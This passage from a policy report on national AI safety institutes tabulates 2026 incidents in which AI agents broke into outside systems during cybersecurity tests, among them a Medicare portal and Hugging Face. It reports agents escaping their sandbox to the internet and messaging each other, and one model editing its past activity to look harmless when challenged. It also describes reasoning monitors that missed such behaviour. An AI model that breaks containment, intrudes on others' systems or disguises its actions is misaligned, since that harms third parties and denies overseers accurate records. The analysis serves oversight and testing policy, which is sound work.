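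So none of these sources counts safety papers alone by country for 2025 or 2026. The totals also depend heavily on definitions. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds 1,282 safety papers in 2025 at the machine-learning and ethics conferences it covers, twice Stanford HAI's figure for security and safety, and it has no national breakdown either. Stanford HAI also reports that American responsible AI papers fell from 788 in 2024 to 394 in 2025, while Chinese ones rose from 322 to 812. It is hard to believe that output really changed that much in one year, so some of the change may come from how the papers were matched to countries.

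Singapore stands out even allowing for these problems. It had fewer than 931 safety papers in ETO's collection, but 165 of them, more than one in six, were among the most cited. In 2025 it also had more responsible AI papers than any other middle power. India had more than 2,300 safety papers, at least two and a half times as many as Singapore, but only about one in 23 was highly cited. Still, that output suggests that India's universities could support a much larger testing effort than the government's $2.5 million will pay for.

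A large research base doesn't necessarily produce a testing institute. Germany published slightly more safety papers than Britain from 2019 to 2024, but of the two, only Britain has a working institute. Switzerland ranks outside all three top tens, yet it produced the Apertus tests.

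## What these programs add to the world's ability to catch AI failures

Budgets, laws and paper counts measure what countries put into AI safety. The failures that came to light in 2026 give some indication of the results, because there is a public record of who noticed most of them.

### Who caught the failures of 2026

In 2026 the public learned of at least eight cases in which AI models broke into or interfered with outsiders' computer systems. The table counts intrusions as one case if the same developer's models caused them in the same company's tests. Irregular is a security company that tests models for several AI developers.

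| Case | When it happened | Who detected it | When it became public | Part played by a middle-power public body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI made the link on 20 July | 16 and 21 July | None in detecting it |
| Claude models broke into outside systems in four incidents | From January | Anthropic, reviewing old test logs in July and August | 30 July and September | None |
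| An OpenAI model broke into a real website during a test by Irregular | No public date | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August | None |
| Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 hacked a company | No public date | Irregular, in late July | 5 August | None |
| Gemini models hacked three companies | May | Irregular, which told Google in late July | September | None |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol acted against outsiders | 25–28 July | The British institute, on 28 July | Early August | Detected it, in its own test |
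| OpenAI agents took over a German wiki | Earlier in 2026 | Some OpenAI staff, reportedly weeks before it became public | By early September | None known |
| An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, reviewing old runs, by 12 August | 23 September | Confirmed the weakness after OpenAI's email |

A middle-power public body detected the failure in only one of the eight cases, when the British institute's own test went wrong. No middle-power government is publicly known to have caught a failure that began in someone else's laboratory. This is weak evidence about the institutes' skill, though, because the other seven cases began with agents run by companies or their contractors, and government testers could not see the logs.

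Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged. OpenAI had several chances to prevent it. In late May, according to its later technical report, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages in an internal software store and getting onto the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June an alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using the store in the same way, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. After another alert on 5 July, they found that someone had taken administrator control of the store. OpenAI closed that route and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, and within a week they had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

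People had seen the warning signs, so more detection would not have helped much here. OpenAI had no rule requiring a halt when such signs appeared, and no one outside the team had the authority to insist on one.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began searching its old test logs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. It went through 141,006 runs and had identified three incidents by the next day. The two victims it managed to reach had noticed nothing. In one incident, Claude had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automatic scanners removed the package after about an hour, apparently without anyone there realising that an AI test had produced it, but 15 systems had already installed it.

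On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular about an intrusion, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI about a similar one. Irregular also informed Google and Meta in late July, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's search of its own logs therefore probably exposed the faults in OpenAI's, Google's and Meta's tests.

Journalists then brought three of the eight cases to the public. Meta confirmed its case after The Information reported it (Fortune, 2026). Google had known about the Gemini intrusions since the end of July but decided that they did not require public disclosure (The Irish Times, *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, 2026). It confirmed them in September after a Wall Street Journal report (both summarised in Kerns, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, 2026). OpenAI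 confirmed the takeover of the German wiki only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, though OpenAI denied that its lawyers had done so (Fortune). Even a safety institute with good testers can't learn from a failure that the developer keeps secret.

### Eighty-three days in Australia

The Australian case is the clearest example of what a middle power can and cannot do about a failure abroad. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, running without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into Medicare's statistics portal early on 19 June and retrieved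 public and non-public files.

Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of old runs, but waited 29 days before telling anyone in Canberra. It then emailed a public address for reporting security problems. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

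OpenAI found no sign that the agent had opened patients' records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said no personal information was exposed, but complained that the company had used a generic address instead of an official channel (Hall, *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere*). OpenAI later told an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

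A larger Australian institute would not have found the breach in June, because it could not see OpenAI's training runs. It might have dealt with the email in hours if OpenAI had known to send it there. A staffed contact point for AI incidents would cost far less than a testing laboratory and, on this evidence, would have been more useful. But it would have saved only days, and OpenAI accounted for most of the 83 days between the breach and the email.

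### When another tester helps

Suppose n teams test a model for a flaw, and each team misses it with probability m. If their misses are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is mⁿ. For example, four such teams that each miss half of all flaws would together miss one in sixteen.

Real teams often use the same methods and so miss the same things. Let c be the share of misses that have a cause common to all the teams, so that if one team misses the flaw, the others do too. The chance that everyone misses it is then:

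c·m + (1 − c)·mⁿ

The first part covers flaws that the teams either all catch or all miss, so extra teams make no difference. The second covers flaws that each team catches or misses independently. The table uses m = 0.5, but its numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured m or c for the national institutes.

| Share of misses with a common cause (c) | One team | Two teams | Four teams | Any number of teams, at best |
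|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38% | 28% | 25% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row, adding a second team helps most, and adding more than four gains almost nothing. Making the four teams less alike would help much more. If c fell from 0.5 to 0.25, the chance that all four miss the flaw would drop from 28 to 17 percent.

So far every team can test the model. Suppose instead that each gets access only one time in five, independently of the others, and that c is 0. A team then finds the flaw with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and fails to find it with probability 0.9. For four teams:

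0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

The chance that nobody catches the flaw rises from 6 to 66 percent. With access this poor, differences between the teams' methods hardly matter, because even if c were 1, that chance would still be only about 70 percent. A country that has excellent tests but can't run them on new models adds very little to the world's chance of catching a flaw before release.

The teams' access may not be independent either. If a single decision gives all four teams access or none, and they get it one time in five, the chance that all four miss a failure is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.06, or about 81 percent. Washington's request to developers in September makes such a decision quite plausible.

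The formula also assumes, optimistically, that one discovery is enough. In one case in the table, OpenAI's responders traced a serious warning to the right evaluation in June but let the evaluation continue.

### Why testers miss the same things

Irregular's test environment is the best real example of a common cause. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all relied on it, and a configuration mistake left their models connected to the internet. An Irregular spokesperson called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, according to The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026). The earliest known intrusion in Irregular's tests dates from January, so some of the world's best-resourced companies missed the fault for about six months.

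National institutes share tools as well. Several run their tests in Inspect, the British software, so a mistake in how it scores answers could mislead all of them at once. Since the code is public, any institute could find such a mistake, but each may assume that another has already checked. Once someone does find a fault, sharing makes it easier to warn the others quickly, as Irregular did with the other developers.

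Shared assumptions are harder to spot than shared software. In September, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious. It had never given a model a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and contained some signs that it was simulated and others that it was real. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs. At that rate, a team that ran the exercise three times would have had a better than 99 percent chance of seeing the problem, but a team that repeated Anthropic's old tests would have missed it, as Anthropic did.

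Britain's AI Security Institute saw something new in the same model because its set-up was different. Anthropic found no attempt to hide evidence in its own four incidents. In the British test, the institute reports, an agent running on Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone challenged it in public. The institute had not planned to test for this, so the finding was partly luck. It is still the best evidence in the 2026 record that a second tester can learn something about a frontier model that its developer has not.

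A shared base model is another common cause of missed failures. Teams that build national models on Llama and assume its original safety training is sound, for instance, will all overlook the same gaps. AI judges can also mislead everyone who uses them. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated.

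Every outside tester also depends on what the developer hands over. Anthropic's first search missed a set of logs containing the fourth incident, and staff found them in August only while collecting material for METR, the American evaluation group. The company then scanned about 481 million logs and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for METR's review improved Anthropic's records before METR had examined anything, but a reviewer who receives only what a company has selected would have missed the same logs.

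METR's agreement deals with this fairly well. It gives METR access to logs from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information, initially for eight weeks. A national institute would do well to ask for the same terms. The agreement also weakens one argument for national institutes, because a private American group can provide a second opinion too. A foreign public institute has to offer something more, such as different tests, knowledge of other languages, or direct contact with the hospitals and banks that a failure would harm.

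### Constraining developers or preparing for their failures

Leicht thinks that middle powers should stop trying to influence how American and Chinese companies develop AI. He believes rules in one market spread to others most easily when officials negotiate them quietly and companies adapt before politicians notice. AI is now too prominent for that, and the US government watches closely for foreign rules on American companies. He argues that attempts to impose such rules will therefore fail and will make Americans more suspicious of AI safety in general. Because the people and money available for safety work are limited, he would rather use them to help middle powers defend themselves against misuse, cope with economic disruption and adopt AI on good terms.

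The 2026 record supports him on defence. When outsiders stopped an attack, they were its targets, such as Hugging Face's security team, PyPI's scanners, and the volunteer who refused malicious code during the British incident. Claude got into several organisations through weak passwords and pages that required no login. Governments can pay to fix such weaknesses without anyone's permission, and the repairs protect against criminals as well as runaway agents.

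However, the Medicare case raises a problem for a strategy that leaves AI development alone. The agent was internal, so Australians were harmed by a model they had neither bought nor adopted. Better defences might have kept it out, but they would not have made OpenAI report the breach sooner. Faster reporting requires a duty on the developer, and the incident has given the Australian government another reason to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

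Leicht expects American companies to turn to Washington when foreign rules become burdensome. His objection seems weakest against a rule requiring developers to tell a country within a few days when their model has broken into a system there. Such a rule would not change how anyone trains a model, and it would cost little to follow. A company would also look bad asking the White House to protect its right to stay silent. Rules that delay a release or force retraining are much more likely to produce the conflict he predicts.

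Testing doesn't fit neatly on either side of Leicht's argument. The British institute never tried to constrain anyone, but it still lost its early access when Washington objected. Leicht puts building strength first, but he leaves open the possibility that middle powers could influence development again once they are stronger.

### Bargaining for access

In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment suggest where that strength might come from. They think a middle power's best choices depend on how fast AI advances and how far the best systems are ahead of cheap or open alternatives. These two factors give four scenarios, which they call Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage. In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large, so the United States has both the means and a reason to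 withhold its best systems. A country might then keep its access by supplying something that American AI companies can't do without. They consider such leverage valuable in almost every future.

For a tester, the size of the gap between open-weight models and the frontier matters more than the speed. If the gap is small, an institute can use open-weight models to study something close to the frontier without asking permission. This is the strongest reason to share Chatham House's preference for open-weight models. If the gap widens, the institute has to negotiate for every model it wants to test early.

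A government negotiating for access to AI models should be clear about whether it wants to use them or test them. Testers need more access than customers, ideally including the logs of the developer's own tests. A country could use its position in chip manufacturing to guarantee its ministries access to the best models and still be unable to find out how those models behave under attack.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) is more cautious about leverage. Europe, Japan and South Korea supply lithography machines, memory chips and materials that American companies need, but Brookings warns that using these supplies to apply pressure would invite confrontation. It would rather make the mutual dependence more visible, to give all sides a reason for restraint. The two approaches may be similar in practice, because showing a partner how much it depends on you is already mild pressure.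 Middle powers could make modest use of their position by quietly asking for test access, which American developers might support because they also benefit when someone finds a flaw early.

### Sharing one testing centre

Brookings also proposes "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers pool whatever needs scale, including large training runs, computing power and testing, while each keeps control over how it uses AI. Under it, Japan and Germany would not each build a full set of cyber ranges, and neither would copy an open-weight model "for symbolic reasons" when it could adapt one safely.

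The incidents have strengthened the case for pooling tests. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. OpenAI (2026) announced a review of how it handles requests to lower safeguards or allow internet access during third-party tests. These are reasonable precautions, but an institute as small as Japan's would struggle to run the tests while also providing secure isolation and live monitoring, and a shared centre could do all three.

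A pooled centre would need a way to stay neutral. If one government hosts it, the others depend on that government's relations with Washington. If developers pay for it, they can hire another evaluator when they dislike the results. Independence from both would not guarantee competence. Irregular made its mistake as an outside evaluator working for several rival companies, so the centre would have to let others inspect its environments as well as its scores.

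Washington might also object. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, to countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft says that joining Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain group, is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether anyone sent the letter, and China's rival organisation was the obvious target, but the wording could also cover a group of allies that demanded American models for testing. A centre that tests models by agreement and shares its results with American agencies would be harder to object to on those grounds.

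### Do separate institutes waste scarce experts?

The case against having many institutes is stronger than their supporters usually admit. Few people can build a realistic cyber range, and frontier developers pay them more than any government does. When Germany, Canada and Japan each recruit a small team, all three spend their first years relearning what the British already know, and perhaps none becomes good enough to find a subtle flaw. The formula partly supports this argument. With c at 0.5, going from three teams to four lowers the chance that all of them miss a flaw only from 31 to 28 percent. Merging the four would be worthwhile if the combined team missed fewer than 28 percent of flaws.

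More testers also create more chances of an accident. At least six of the eight cases in the table happened during cybersecurity tests, and more institutes would run more of these tests. Each new site where agents run with their safeguards off needs containment that Irregular and the British institute failed to provide despite their experience.

But a merger would make everything depend on one set of assumptions and one access agreement. If the merged team never thinks of running an exercise without a permitted solution, its other tests won't show what Mythos 5 does in one, however well the team runs them. If Washington asks developers to withhold a model from that team, nobody outside the United States sees it early. The value of a merger also depends heavily on c, and anyone who sees separate institutes only as waste is assuming that they think alike. If the four teams really missed flaws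 independently, a merged team would have to miss fewer than 6 percent of them to do as well, which seems out of reach.

They are partly right now, because many institutes use the same software, public benchmarks and kinds of AI judge. That is a reason to make the institutes more different before closing any. Two larger teams would be a compromise between four small teams and one large one. If doubling a team's size cut its misses from 50 to 35 percent, then with c at 0.5, two such teams would both miss a flaw about 24 percent of the time, less often than all four small teams would. They would do better if they used different tools and had access agreements that no single government could suspend.

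Tests in local languages duplicate very little other work. Hardly anyone outside Kenya would have written the M-Pesa fraud task, for example. These tests also need less computing power and fewer hacking specialists, and they are safe to run on simulated accounts. A sensible division of labour would put the dangerous cyber and weapons tests in two or three well-guarded centres, while each country would write tests in its own languages and respond promptly when a developer reports a break-in.
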